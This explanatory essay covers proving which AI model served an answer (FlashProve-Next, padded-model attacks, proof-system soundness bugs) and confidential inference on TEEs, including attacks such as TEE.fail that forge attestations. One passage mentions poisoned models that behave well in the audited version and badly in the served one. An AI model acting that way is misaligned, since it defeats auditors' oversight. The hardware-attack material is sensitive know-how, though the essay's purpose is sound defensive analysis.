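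How often this happens depends on the surrogate. Song cites a system by Lim and Yong whose surrogate agreed with a 32-bit floating-point version about 85% of the time when both always took the highest-scoring token. Disagreement is more likely in long answers because they contain more near-ties, and a single near-tie can be enough to cause it.

A failed proof also leaks information. Whether two scores were nearly tied depends on the weights and on everything the model read, including any instructions the provider keeps secret. Someone who sends many prompts and notes which answers the provider can't prove therefore learns a little about the weights and those instructions. Song calculates that one failure in 2²⁰ answers, about one in a million, is too many for strict zero knowledge, because after about a million requests an attacker would have a real chance of telling the service apart from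 an imitation made without the secrets. This is a demanding standard, and one failed proof reveals very little. But the provider can't fix the leak by reporting failed proofs as outages, because those outages would depend on the same secrets.

One solution is to serve the surrogate to everyone, as Sable's design requires, but the provider then gives up the fast, well-tested software that the rest of the industry uses. Solberg's timings imply that the integer version took nearly twice as long to run as an ordinary 8-bit one.

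Proving the surrogate while serving the original could also help someone hide bad behaviour. Song points to work on poisoned models that give different outputs on two installations because of harmless rounding differences. In principle, a model could behave well in the version that auditors prove and badly in the version that customers use.

### Checking samples of the native run

Song's own proposal, FlashProve-Next (November 2026), keeps the ordinary serving software and checks its arithmetic afterwards.

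1. Before the service starts, the provider commits to the weights as deployed, the number formats, any hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens and a bound on the rounding error of each type of operation.
2. While the model answers, the software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication, along with some other intermediate values.
3. Once the answer is complete, the provider commits to the recording. A hash of that commitment, the request and the answer then selects random pieces of the computation.
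4. For each selected piece, the provider proves that the recorded output lies within the permitted rounding distance of the correct result for the recorded inputs.

Each check starts from recorded inputs so that rounding errors don't build up from one piece to the next, which is why the software has to record so much. Song also tried recording values only at the boundaries between layers. For one small model, the rigorous error bound was then about 10⁸⁷ times the size of the change the layer actually made, so practically any output would have passed.

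On honest runs, none of the 392,928 pieces from two small models fell outside its bound. Song later found no false rejections among 1.85 million matrix-multiplication and routing checks on five models. However, a default speed setting in PyTorch put results outside their bounds, in one case for 2,268 of 3,024 recorded rows. Providers would have to change the numerical settings, which reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7% in Song's tests.

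By default, FlashProve-Next is designed to catch a provider when at least half of the computation, weighted by the compute each part requires, is bad. Each random sample then misses the bad part with probability at most 1/2, so the probability that all 105 samples miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

The 105 samples are needed because a cheating provider can retry in private, changing a random value in its commitment each time, until the selection avoids every bad piece. Twenty samples would bring the chance of success down to one in a million for a single attempt, but Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service. With 105 samples, the chance across all those attempts is 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. That is half the overall target of 2⁻⁴⁰, and the other half covers the remaining ways the proof could fail. With 104 samples, the private attempts alone would use up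 the whole allowance.

The provider draws 105 samples from each of three pools: computation on the prompt, computation for the generated text, and token choices. A single pool for all computation would be easy to exploit. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate all of it with a cheap model and keep the substituted share far below one half.

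Song warns that at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, on every response, and still be accepted. The formal guarantee does not rule this out, but the checks are stricter than it suggests, because a single bad sample makes the proof fail. If 10% of a pool is bad, 105 samples all miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. A provider with only one attempt would almost certainly fail, but one that can retry in private would probably succeed quite soon. If only 1% is bad, the proof passes more than a third of the time on the first attempt. Lowering the guarantee's threshold from one half to 10% takes 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

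An auditor can prevent most private retries by supplying the random seed only after the provider has committed. Song's lighter setting relies on this and uses 51 samples per pool (153 in total), with a target of about one in a million. The table gives the measured results for complete answers.

| Model | Samples | GPU | Total time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
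| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The conversation in the first row was only 152 tokens long, and proving it took about 1,000 times as long as generating it. The last row mainly shows that the software can handle a larger model. With two samples per pool, a provider that faked half of one pool would pass one time in four.

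Song also ran 13 cheating attempts against the 0.6-billion-weight model, including altered weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest run.

These models are small, and Song acknowledges that work remains. A test with a 30-billion-weight model covered only one component, used public weights and did not tie the result to the served answer. In the latest version, recording reduced throughput by 1% to 13%. Part of the security argument for that version is unfinished, including a full proof that it hides the information it is meant to hide.

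The method itself is weaker on long texts. At about 32,000 tokens, a provider that somehow knew in advance which earlier tokens mattered least could skip more than half of the computation and stay within the rounding bounds. Recording one extra number for each attention head and token reduces the share it could skip to about a third. Song also excludes some cheats that exploit the checks themselves, because catching them would make proving require much more computation.

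FlashProve-Next therefore seems like a good answer to the surrogate problem in principle, and a long way from covering a frontier model in practice.

### Valid equations can take very little work

Even if the proved model is exactly the one served, a valid proof does not show how much computing went into an answer. A provider that knows a secret weight is zero can skip multiplying by it, and the equation still holds.

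Gong and colleagues extended this idea to whole language models in their Hollow-LLM attack. They showed that a provider can choose secret weights that leave much of a declared large model idle, so that a much smaller model gives exactly the same answers. The provider commits to the large model but serves the small one, and can still produce a valid proof whenever an auditor asks, without breaking any cryptography or changing its commitment.

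In their test, the declared model had 12 layers and a width of 1,024, but the model served had 6 layers and a width of 512. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small one to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write. The proofs for the padded model and the honest large model were the same size, and both passed. Making a proof for the padded model took nearly five times as long as for the small model alone, so the provider saves money only if auditors rarely ask for proofs.

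The conference reviewers accepted the paper but doubted that providers have a motive to exaggerate a model's size. They argued that users mostly judge a model by the quality of its answers, so users may notice a large exaggeration, while a small one may save the provider too little to matter. Gong and colleagues reply that prices and quotas often depend on declared size, and that even modest savings add up across a large service.

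For an ordinary chatbot, I find the reviewers' doubt fairly persuasive.

The gap matters more to an inspector checking how a data centre has used its chips. An operator could submit proofs about a large padded model to account for its chips, and use the spare capacity for something else.

The attack works only if the provider chose the weights itself and keeps them secret. If the weights are public, anyone can hash the file, compare the result with the commitment and look for idle parts. The same applies when the commitment has to match a known reference model. A developer that won't publish its weights could perhaps let a trusted auditor inspect them once and confirm the commitment.

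Otherwise, the available checks are partial. A provider could prove that its weights aren't all zero, but Gong and colleagues point out that this adds a lot of proving work and that non-zero weights can also be idle. They also suggest giving the model difficult prompts during audits, or switching off parts of it to see whether its answers get worse. Trusted hardware could add evidence about which program ran.

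For most customers, a test of the model's quality would probably be more useful than a test of its size. An auditor can test the model with its own questions and require proofs for the answers. Later proofs against the same commitment then show that customers are getting the model the auditor tested, however much computation it uses.

### How a proof system can accept a false statement

This section has so far assumed that the proofs are sound. Soundness depends on the hash functions, the security settings and the code, and researchers have found problems in all three.

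The usual security argument for the Fiat–Shamir transform assumes that the hash function that generates the challenges gives perfectly random answers, but a real hash function is a short public program. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploited this difference to attack a standard type of proof system based on sumcheck. They designed a computation that includes the Fiat–Shamir hash, so it can predict the challenge and make a false result pass.

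The result rules out a general proof that the Fiat-Shamir transform is secure. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Schneier called the result exciting in theory but considered the situations it covers highly contrived. He wrote, "I don't see it leading to any practical real-world cryptanalysis."

An ordinary language model doesn't compute the hash function used to generate the proof's challenges. A model with secret weights is slightly more concerning because the provider chooses part of the computation, but building a hash function out of a language model's weights seems far-fetched. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the challenge hash out of the proved computation. FlashProve-Next does this by using one hash function inside the proof and a different one for the challenges.

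Simple programming mistakes have been more dangerous. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a class of bugs called Frozen Heart, which let malicious users forge proofs in several implementations. The bugs came from insecure implementations of the Fiat–Shamir transform, which typically left part of the public statement out of the hash. If the software left out the model's answer, for example, a provider could learn the challenges first and then look for a false answer that fits them. The fix is to hash the entire statement before deriving any challenge.

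### The disproved conjectures about error-correcting codes

In hash-based systems such as FlashProve and Sable, the number of random positions the verifier has to inspect depends on how many errors a false proof must contain.

For a code that doubles the length of the data, the proved results let designers count on errors in only about 29% of positions. Each inspection then misses the errors with probability about 0.71, so it takes 200 inspections to reduce the risk of missing them every time to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If designers could count on errors in half of all positions, each inspection would miss with probability 1/2, and 100 inspections would give the same security. Many projects relied on an unproved conjecture that allowed roughly 100 inspections, which made their proofs about half as long.

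In November 2025, several groups showed that the conjecture fails for some of these settings. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproves versions of it that underpin FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR, four protocols used in many proof systems. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) contains both negative results and positive ones that support the more cautious settings. *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) examines systems that calculate with small primes, as Sable does.

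According to *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025), fixing the problem by moving to fully proved settings roughly doubles proof size and checking time but hardly affects proving time. Moving to the nearest settings that nobody has disproved adds only 2% to 3%, but those settings still rest on a conjecture. Researchers continue to narrow the gap between the proved and disproved settings. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gives a further counterexample, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the questions for which the Ethereum Foundation is offering a prize.

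The faster version of FlashProve-Next first inspected 100 positions, a number based on a provisional analysis. Raising it to 128 met the security target under the most conservative bound on the code. In Song's measurements, the proof still fitted into 8 MiB and proving took no longer.

### Missing rules in the circuit

A proof system can also work correctly but check the wrong equations. For example, the rounding check for 1,000 divided by 256 requires 1,000 + 128 = 256*q* + *s*, with *s* between 0 and 255. If the programmer leaves out the limit on *s*, a prover can claim *q* = 0 with *s* = 1,128, and the verifier will accept it.

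Ordinary testing easily misses this kind of bug, because honest runs give the right result whether or not the rule is missing. To find it, testers have to try to cheat. Song tried 33 forgeries and other forms of tampering on an early version of FlashProve-Next. The software rejected them all, but such tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of.

Outside audits and machine-checked proofs go further. ZK Security, the firm that published Mohnblatt's article, reports finding vulnerabilities in several major projects, including Halo2, the proof system that ZKML uses. It also offers a tool for building circuits whose correctness can be machine-checked. For FlashProve-Next, Song has machine-checked much of the underlying mathematics, but not the link between that mathematics and the code that builds the full circuit. Buyers should therefore ask which parts of a system a machine-checked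 proof covers.

### Does the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis concerned the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The hypothesis was that the worst cases take exponential time.

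The refutation doesn't undermine the proof systems described here, because none of them assumes the hypothesis. Hash-based systems depend on hash functions that nobody can break in practice, and systems such as zkLLM and NanoZK depend on certain elliptic-curve problems being hard. The sumcheck protocol and the random checks on matrix products rest on plain algebra. The results about error-correcting codes are also mathematical and don't depend on how fast anyone can solve SAT.

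The refutation of ETH bears indirectly on hash functions, since an attacker can write the task of breaking one as a SAT problem. But *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and a common hash function needs on the order of a hundred thousand. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler argument from November, but a simpler refutation does not by itself provide an attack on a hash function of fixed size.

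On 6 December 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported that a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash is vulnerable to today's computers. Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide the origin of payments. The foundation urged its users to withdraw their funds, but said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Different proof systems rely on different cryptography, so this doesn't mean that proofs about AI models are broken. But it matters to anyone who wants to keep proofs as long-term evidence, because once an attack on a proof system exists, an old proof is convincing only if someone can show that it dates from before the attack was feasible.

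### A correct computation can give a false answer

Suppose a borrower runs a lender's credit model on their bank statements and sends back only the score and a proof. If the borrower first deletes three missed payments from the file, the model will calculate an excellent score and the proof will still be valid. Zero knowledge makes the fraud harder to spot, because the lender never sees the file.

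If the bank signs its statements, the lender can ask the borrower to prove both that the score is correct and that the hidden file carries the bank's signature. The lender then relies on the bank's honesty instead of the borrower's. Somebody still has to vouch for the facts, and many useful inputs, such as web pages or a patient's description of symptoms, come with no signature from anyone who knows whether they are true.

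AI agents make this problem more common because they act on search results, databases and messages from other programs. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that such material is true. The provider must commit to a tool's result before learning which parts of the computation the verifier will check. This prevents the provider from changing the result later, but not from inventing it in the first place.

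Hidden prompts raise a similar problem. FlashProve-Next lets a provider prove that it used the prompt it committed to without revealing that prompt. If the prompt tells the model to recommend a sponsor's products, the provider can still produce a valid proof for each biased recommendation.

The model can also be wrong. If its weights lead it to give the wrong dose of a medicine, the proof shows only that those weights produced that dose. After an accident, this still helps investigators rule out a secretly substituted model. To find out whether the dose is right, a doctor has to check it against something other than the model.

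## How does a trusted execution environment keep prompts and weights secret?

A provider that proves its own answers still reads every prompt. In a trusted execution environment, the provider runs the machine, but the hardware stops it from seeing the data the model is processing.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, starts from the fact that inference needs full access to the prompt, the answer and the weights. The designer must therefore confine that access to one environment that outsiders can check.

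Suppose a lawyer wants a confidential service to summarise a draft merger agreement.

### Preparing the machine

Before the lawyer sends anything, the server's processor starts a confidential virtual machine, which has its own operating system and keeps its memory hidden from the hypervisor. Intel's version is called TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Both protect a whole virtual machine, including its memory and the contents of its processor registers. The main difference is that Intel manages the protection with a signed software module that runs in a special processor mode, while AMD uses a small separate security processor on the same chip.

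*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key. An engine in the memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it as it returns. An administrator who copies the server's memory therefore gets ciphertext.

As the virtual machine starts, the platform measures what it loads. A common method keeps a running hash in a protected register, which starts at zero. For each component, such as the firmware, the operating system and the program that serves the model, the platform computes

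new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

The final value changes if any component changes or if the same components load in a different order. The program can't set the register back to an earlier value without a restart.

Language models mostly run on GPUs, however, and TDX and SEV-SNP by themselves protect only the processor and its memory. The GPU needs its code and data unencrypted, and the connection between the two chips passes through hardware that the host controls. Nvidia added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. It works only together with a confidential virtual machine, and Gu, Stephen and colleagues describe the main steps:

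1. The GPU starts, and accepts only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a master key, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU signs a report of its identity, firmware and security settings. The signing key traces back to a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture. The virtual machine checks this report before it uses the GPU.
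4. The GPU closes most of its memory (90%, for example) to direct access from outside.

From then on, the virtual machine encrypts data before placing it in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies the data and decrypts it. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) counted 44 keys protecting six data paths between the chips and found that confidential mode hides 99.78% of the GPU's control registers from the host.

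While running, the H100 protects its memory with access rules rather than encryption, because the memory sits inside the same package as the GPU and Nvidia's threat model treats opening the package and probing the connections as impractical. Before the host moves the GPU to another customer, a security engine on the chip wipes the memory so the next virtual machine can't read the previous one's data.

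Some information still gets out. Gu, Valdez and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The system encrypts the commands sent to the GPU's management processor, but not the records that organise the queue of commands. The researchers found those records in the host's memory by searching for a table whose first entry contains the table's own address. An observer can also time the traffic, which reveals something about the pattern of work, though not the text of the merger agreement.

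The largest models are also too big for one GPU. Gu, Stephen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the H100's software did not yet support confidential mode across several GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between GPUs out of their analysis. Buyers of a confidential service for a frontier model therefore have reason to ask how it protects those links.

### Sending the prompt

The virtual machine now creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside. The lawyer's laptop picks a random number, known as a nonce, and asks for an attestation. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and also covers the nonce and the virtual machine's public key. The laptop then checks four things:

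- The signature traces back to Intel or AMD, so the statement comes from a genuine chip.
- The measurement matches a version of the software that the laptop's user accepts.
- The nonce is the one the laptop just sent, so nobody is replaying an old statement.
- The encryption key is the one in the signed statement.

The last check prevents the provider from substituting its own key. If the key arrived separately, a dishonest provider could send the laptop a valid attestation from an uncompromised machine, followed by the provider's own key. The laptop would then encrypt the merger agreement with that key, and the provider could read it.

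The laptop also needs evidence about the GPU. It can check Nvidia's signed report itself or rely on the virtual machine to check it, since the measured code includes the software that does this.

If everything matches, the laptop encrypts the prompt to the attested key. The provider's ordinary servers pass the ciphertext along but cannot read it. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again for the GPU, and receives the model's output over the same protected link. It then encrypts the answer for the laptop.

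*Private Inference*, a product page from Phala, which sells this kind of service, describes how a customer can check the environment before sending any data. The customer's software requests a TDX attestation with a fresh nonce and verifies it locally. If the customer has supplied a list of accepted hashes, the software also compares the measurement with that list. Without the list, the customer learns that the chip is genuine but has not checked which release is running on it.

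Prompts stay secret from the service provider only if they are decrypted inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler design in which the provider decrypts the prompt on an ordinary server and then forwards it to the protected environment. This design can still keep the weights secret, but the provider sees the prompt. A service that truthfully advertises confidential computing may therefore still be able to read its customers' prompts.

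### Connecting the measurement to the code

A matching measurement shows the lawyer that the expected file is running. To know that the file keeps prompts private, the lawyer also needs someone to read the source code and confirm that the file was built from it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the source code available to everyone with a stake in the system's security. If the code is public, customers can inspect it themselves or pay someone else to, rather than having to rely on the model's owner and the cloud provider.

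The second step is difficult because compiling the same source twice often produces different files. Build tools insert dates, file paths or other details of the machine. A reproducible build removes these differences, so others can compile the source themselves and check that their hash matches that of the published program. Without this check, whoever builds the program could add a few lines that copy prompts elsewhere, and an audit of the published source would not find them. The alternative is to analyse the compiled file with specialised tools, which is slower and probably less conclusive.

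The protected program should also be small. It usually includes an operating system, a GPU driver and large libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them could expose the prompt from inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the model needs. I expect this to be difficult because the software that serves large models is big and changes often.

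### Releasing weights only to approved machines

The same hardware can protect a developer's weights from the company that hosts the model. A developer may want to run its model in another company's cloud, or inside a bank that refuses to send data out. In an ordinary installation, the host can copy the weights, and the developer has only a contract forbidding it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out the following arrangement:

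1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file. A key management system, which is a service that stores keys and decides who may use them, holds the decryption key.
2. The protected environment starts, copies in the encrypted file and sends the key service an attestation with a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the attestation against the developer's policy. If it matches, the service encrypts the decryption key to the temporary public key and sends it back.
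4. The environment decrypts the weights in its protected memory and loads the model.

A thief who takes the disks or a cloud administrator who copies the storage gets an encrypted file. The program that loads the weights contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect it, and the developer can reuse it for other models.

The key service then becomes an obvious target. The cloud company's own key service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. The developer could remove that risk by running the key service on its own machines, but it would then have to build and secure the service. It could also put the key service inside a protected environment, so that the key never exists outside one.

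Old software is another risk, so developers need to withdraw approval from versions found to be flawed. Suppose researchers find a flaw in last year's version of the loading program. If the developer forgets to remove that version from the policy, an attacker can run it, obtain the key with a valid attestation and use the flaw to extract the weights.

This arrangement protects only the copies it covers. If the developer trained the model on ordinary servers or keeps an unencrypted backup, a thief can steal the weights from there. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* strongly recommends confidential computing once it is available. According to a summary of the report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware should also resist physical attack. Current server chips don't meet that condition, so an operator of TDX or SEV-SNP machines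 would also need guards, locked rooms and tamper detection.

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing model weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a model's builder signs a set of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets them. The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said the standard "protects the model from the customer".

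OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is evidence that others can reproduce the build.

The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs both the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec seems right to me that a pass shows the protocol's logic works as written, and that a builder still has to test the machines it plans to use. The standard also can't distinguish a legitimate hardware key from one an attacker has extracted.

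### What users of existing services can check

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all have private AI services in production. It mentions protection from court orders as one reason for wanting them. In its copyright case against OpenAI, for example, the New York Times obtained an order for 20 million user chats. A provider can't hand over conversations that it never had in readable form, but this helps only if nothing saves a readable copy after the model has answered.

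Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. Apple also records the measurement of each release in a public transparency log, and the user's device sends requests only to servers whose software is listed there. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

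This is a strong design for checking software, because Apple can't give one customer a different version without logging it or failing the check. But Apple makes the chip, the server software and the device that performs the check, so a user has to trust one company in all three roles.

WhatsApp's Private Processing has a similar structure but uses other companies' chips. Meta introduced it in 2025 for optional features such as summarising unread messages. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and sending them to an ordinary AI service would undo that. The app instead sends them through a third-party relay to confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode. Before sending the messages, it compares the server's measurement with a log that another company keeps. Few users will look at this log, so they benefit only if researchers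 inspect it and the app really performs the comparison.

Cohere's encrypted Model Vault gives each business customer a dedicated installation. It uses either TDX or SEV-SNP together with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. According to Kerner, Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies. Cohere registers the expected measurements with Intel's attestation service, which compares them with what a virtual machine loads when it starts. Customers can also run their own checks with open-source tools.

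At launch, Cohere had not yet released the source code of the software that serves the model, though it planned to. Customers could therefore confirm that the approved software was running but could not read its code to see whether it logged prompts. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. To protect a prompt, a customer would have to check the verification report before sending it, because a report that arrives with the answer is too late.

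OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested environments that customers can verify, and that OpenAI is adding capacity but has given no date for general release. OpenAI's own site broadly confirms some of this. It lists "Private Intelligence" among the company's business products, and a job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, describes a team that uses TEEs and end-to-end encryption to keep data private "even from OpenAI". These sources don't specify which measurements a customer should accept or who has read the code, so it is too early to compare the service with Apple's.

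OpenAI also wants to detect misuse without letting its staff read prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related conversations. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the checks find a problem, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. The exception is images that the system flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

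The automated checker has to read the conversations, so its code matters as much as the model's. OpenAI describes who holds the keys but not what protects the conversations while the checker reads them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali of OpenAI argues that confidential computing and attestation can support both privacy and safety. This is plausible if customers can also verify what the checker is allowed to report.

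Anthropic has taken a different approach for its business customers. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says these customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automatic monitoring sends its alerts to them. The report presents both this system and OpenAI's test as part of a move from promises to technical guarantees. But control over stored data doesn't by itself hide a prompt from the operator while the model is processing it.

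### What the protection costs

Confidential mode slows a large language model only a little. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100, Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost zero for long texts and for the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion weights. Their team included staff of Phala, which sells a confidential computing service. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who don't sell such a service, found in 2025 that confidential mode reduced the throughput of language models on the H100 by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses when the GPU received longer inputs or more requests at once.

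These numbers fit how the hardware works. The GPU calculates at its usual speed because it doesn't encrypt its own memory. The extra work comes from encrypting data that moves between the processor and the GPU. The weights cross only once, when the model loads, and after that a chatbot moves mostly short pieces of text. Larger models also spend more time calculating for each piece of text they move. A program that constantly moves data between the two chips would slow down much more.

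Confidential inference can also run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs and found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. Those percentages compare a protected CPU with an unprotected one, and both are usually far slower than a GPU for a large model.

An 8% loss of throughput means a provider needs about 9% more GPUs to serve the same customers. By comparison, making a Sable proof took about 90 times as long as running an ordinary version of the model. Cohere charges no extra for its encrypted service, which is consistent with the low overhead, although a company may also absorb costs to win customers. For most buyers, setting up and checking attestation probably costs more than the lost speed.

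Two cryptographic methods hide the prompt without relying on a chip maker, but they are far slower. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the user can open. In a 2025 paper, Moon and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model that has only about 110 million weights and doesn't write text. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the method too immature for AI inference at the scale and speed that services need. Multi-party computation keeps the data secret unless too many of the parties collude. Allen and colleagues give a figure of five minutes per token for a seven-billion-weight model, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. Both methods could suit a small model and a very sensitive question, such as one about a genetic test, but neither is close to practical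 for an ordinary chatbot.

### Who the user still has to trust

The low cost of TEEs comes with more parties to trust than these methods require. For the lawyer's merger agreement, they include:

- The chip makers, which usually means Nvidia as well as Intel or AMD. Outsiders can't inspect much of their work. Gu, Stephen and colleagues had to reconstruct Nvidia's design from patents, presentations and experiments, because only one part of the system, a driver, was open source. Nvidia's patents and one of the presentations even disagree about which component produces the attestation report.
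- The authors of the code inside, including the libraries, the operating system and any software that looks for abuse. All of it can potentially read the agreement.
- Whoever checks that code and confirms that the running file matches it. If nobody has done this, the lawyer's laptop is comparing one unexplained hash with another.
- The maker of the app on the laptop. An update could remove the check or accept a new measurement, and most users would never notice.
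- Whoever has physical access to the server, since researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips.

A service that uses a relay to hide the user's network address adds the relay operator to this list, though the relay handles only ciphertext. The relay operator and the provider would have to cooperate to link a request to a person, and even then they couldn't read the request without also breaking the protected environment.

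## Can the hardware protection or its attestation be broken?

Researchers have broken both the hardware protection and its attestation. Since the autumn of 2025 they have read the memory of protected machines, forged attestations, and run unprotected AI software that passed the checks for protected software. The best-known attacks need brief physical access to the server. Chip makers and their critics disagree about whether such attacks should count as security failures.

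### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

A protected virtual machine keeps its encrypted data in memory modules that plug into the server's circuit board. Someone who can open the server can place a small board called an interposer between a module and its slot. All traffic between the processor and that module then passes through the interposer, though only in encrypted form.

This would matter less if the encryption looked random each time. But Intel's and AMD's server chips use deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address in memory and the data:

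ciphertext = *E*(key, address, data)

Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, and the interposer records the ciphertexts 7F, 7F, C2 and 7F (real ones are longer). An attacker without the key can tell that the third answer differs from the others, and an attacker who learns any one answer can work out the other three. Attackers can also build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings for data they can predict.

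Intel's older protected memory for personal computers didn't have this weakness because it mixed in a value that changed with every write (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Intel stopped doing this when it moved the technology to servers and raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) exploited the change using an interposer setup built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which a cloud operator already has.

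Their main target was the Intel program that certifies each machine's attestation keys. To sign, the program works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using a table of precomputed values. The researchers matched ciphertexts in the memory traffic to entries in the table, which revealed the secret number and then the signing key. The attack needed only one signature and worked on a machine with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status.

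On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides the ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, but not from an interposer.

Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in its existing chips, so they will keep the weakness.

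### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen prompt

An attacker with the stolen key can sign a false report that any program, on any computer, is running inside TDX. The forged report would pass all four checks made by the lawyer's laptop, which would then encrypt the merger agreement to a key the attacker holds.

The same trick works on model weights, because the key service would release the decryption key to the attacker too.

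Nvidia's GPUs produce their own attestation, but Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this while running two applications entirely outside the protected environment, one of them an interface for a language model. Both applications used dstack, a software kit from Phala.

A cloud operator would need to break only one machine. As deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit*, the operator decides where each job runs, so it can send a chosen customer's jobs to the machine whose secrets it has extracted.

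### Encrypted memory that is out of date

Server chips also lack freshness checks, which verify that memory holds the latest value written to it. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, it decrypts correctly and the processor uses the old data.

Battering RAM used this gap shortly before TEE.fail. Its interposer made two addresses point to the same memory, so the attacker could save ciphertext and replay it later (Keysight, 2025). Newer DDR5 memory blocks that trick.

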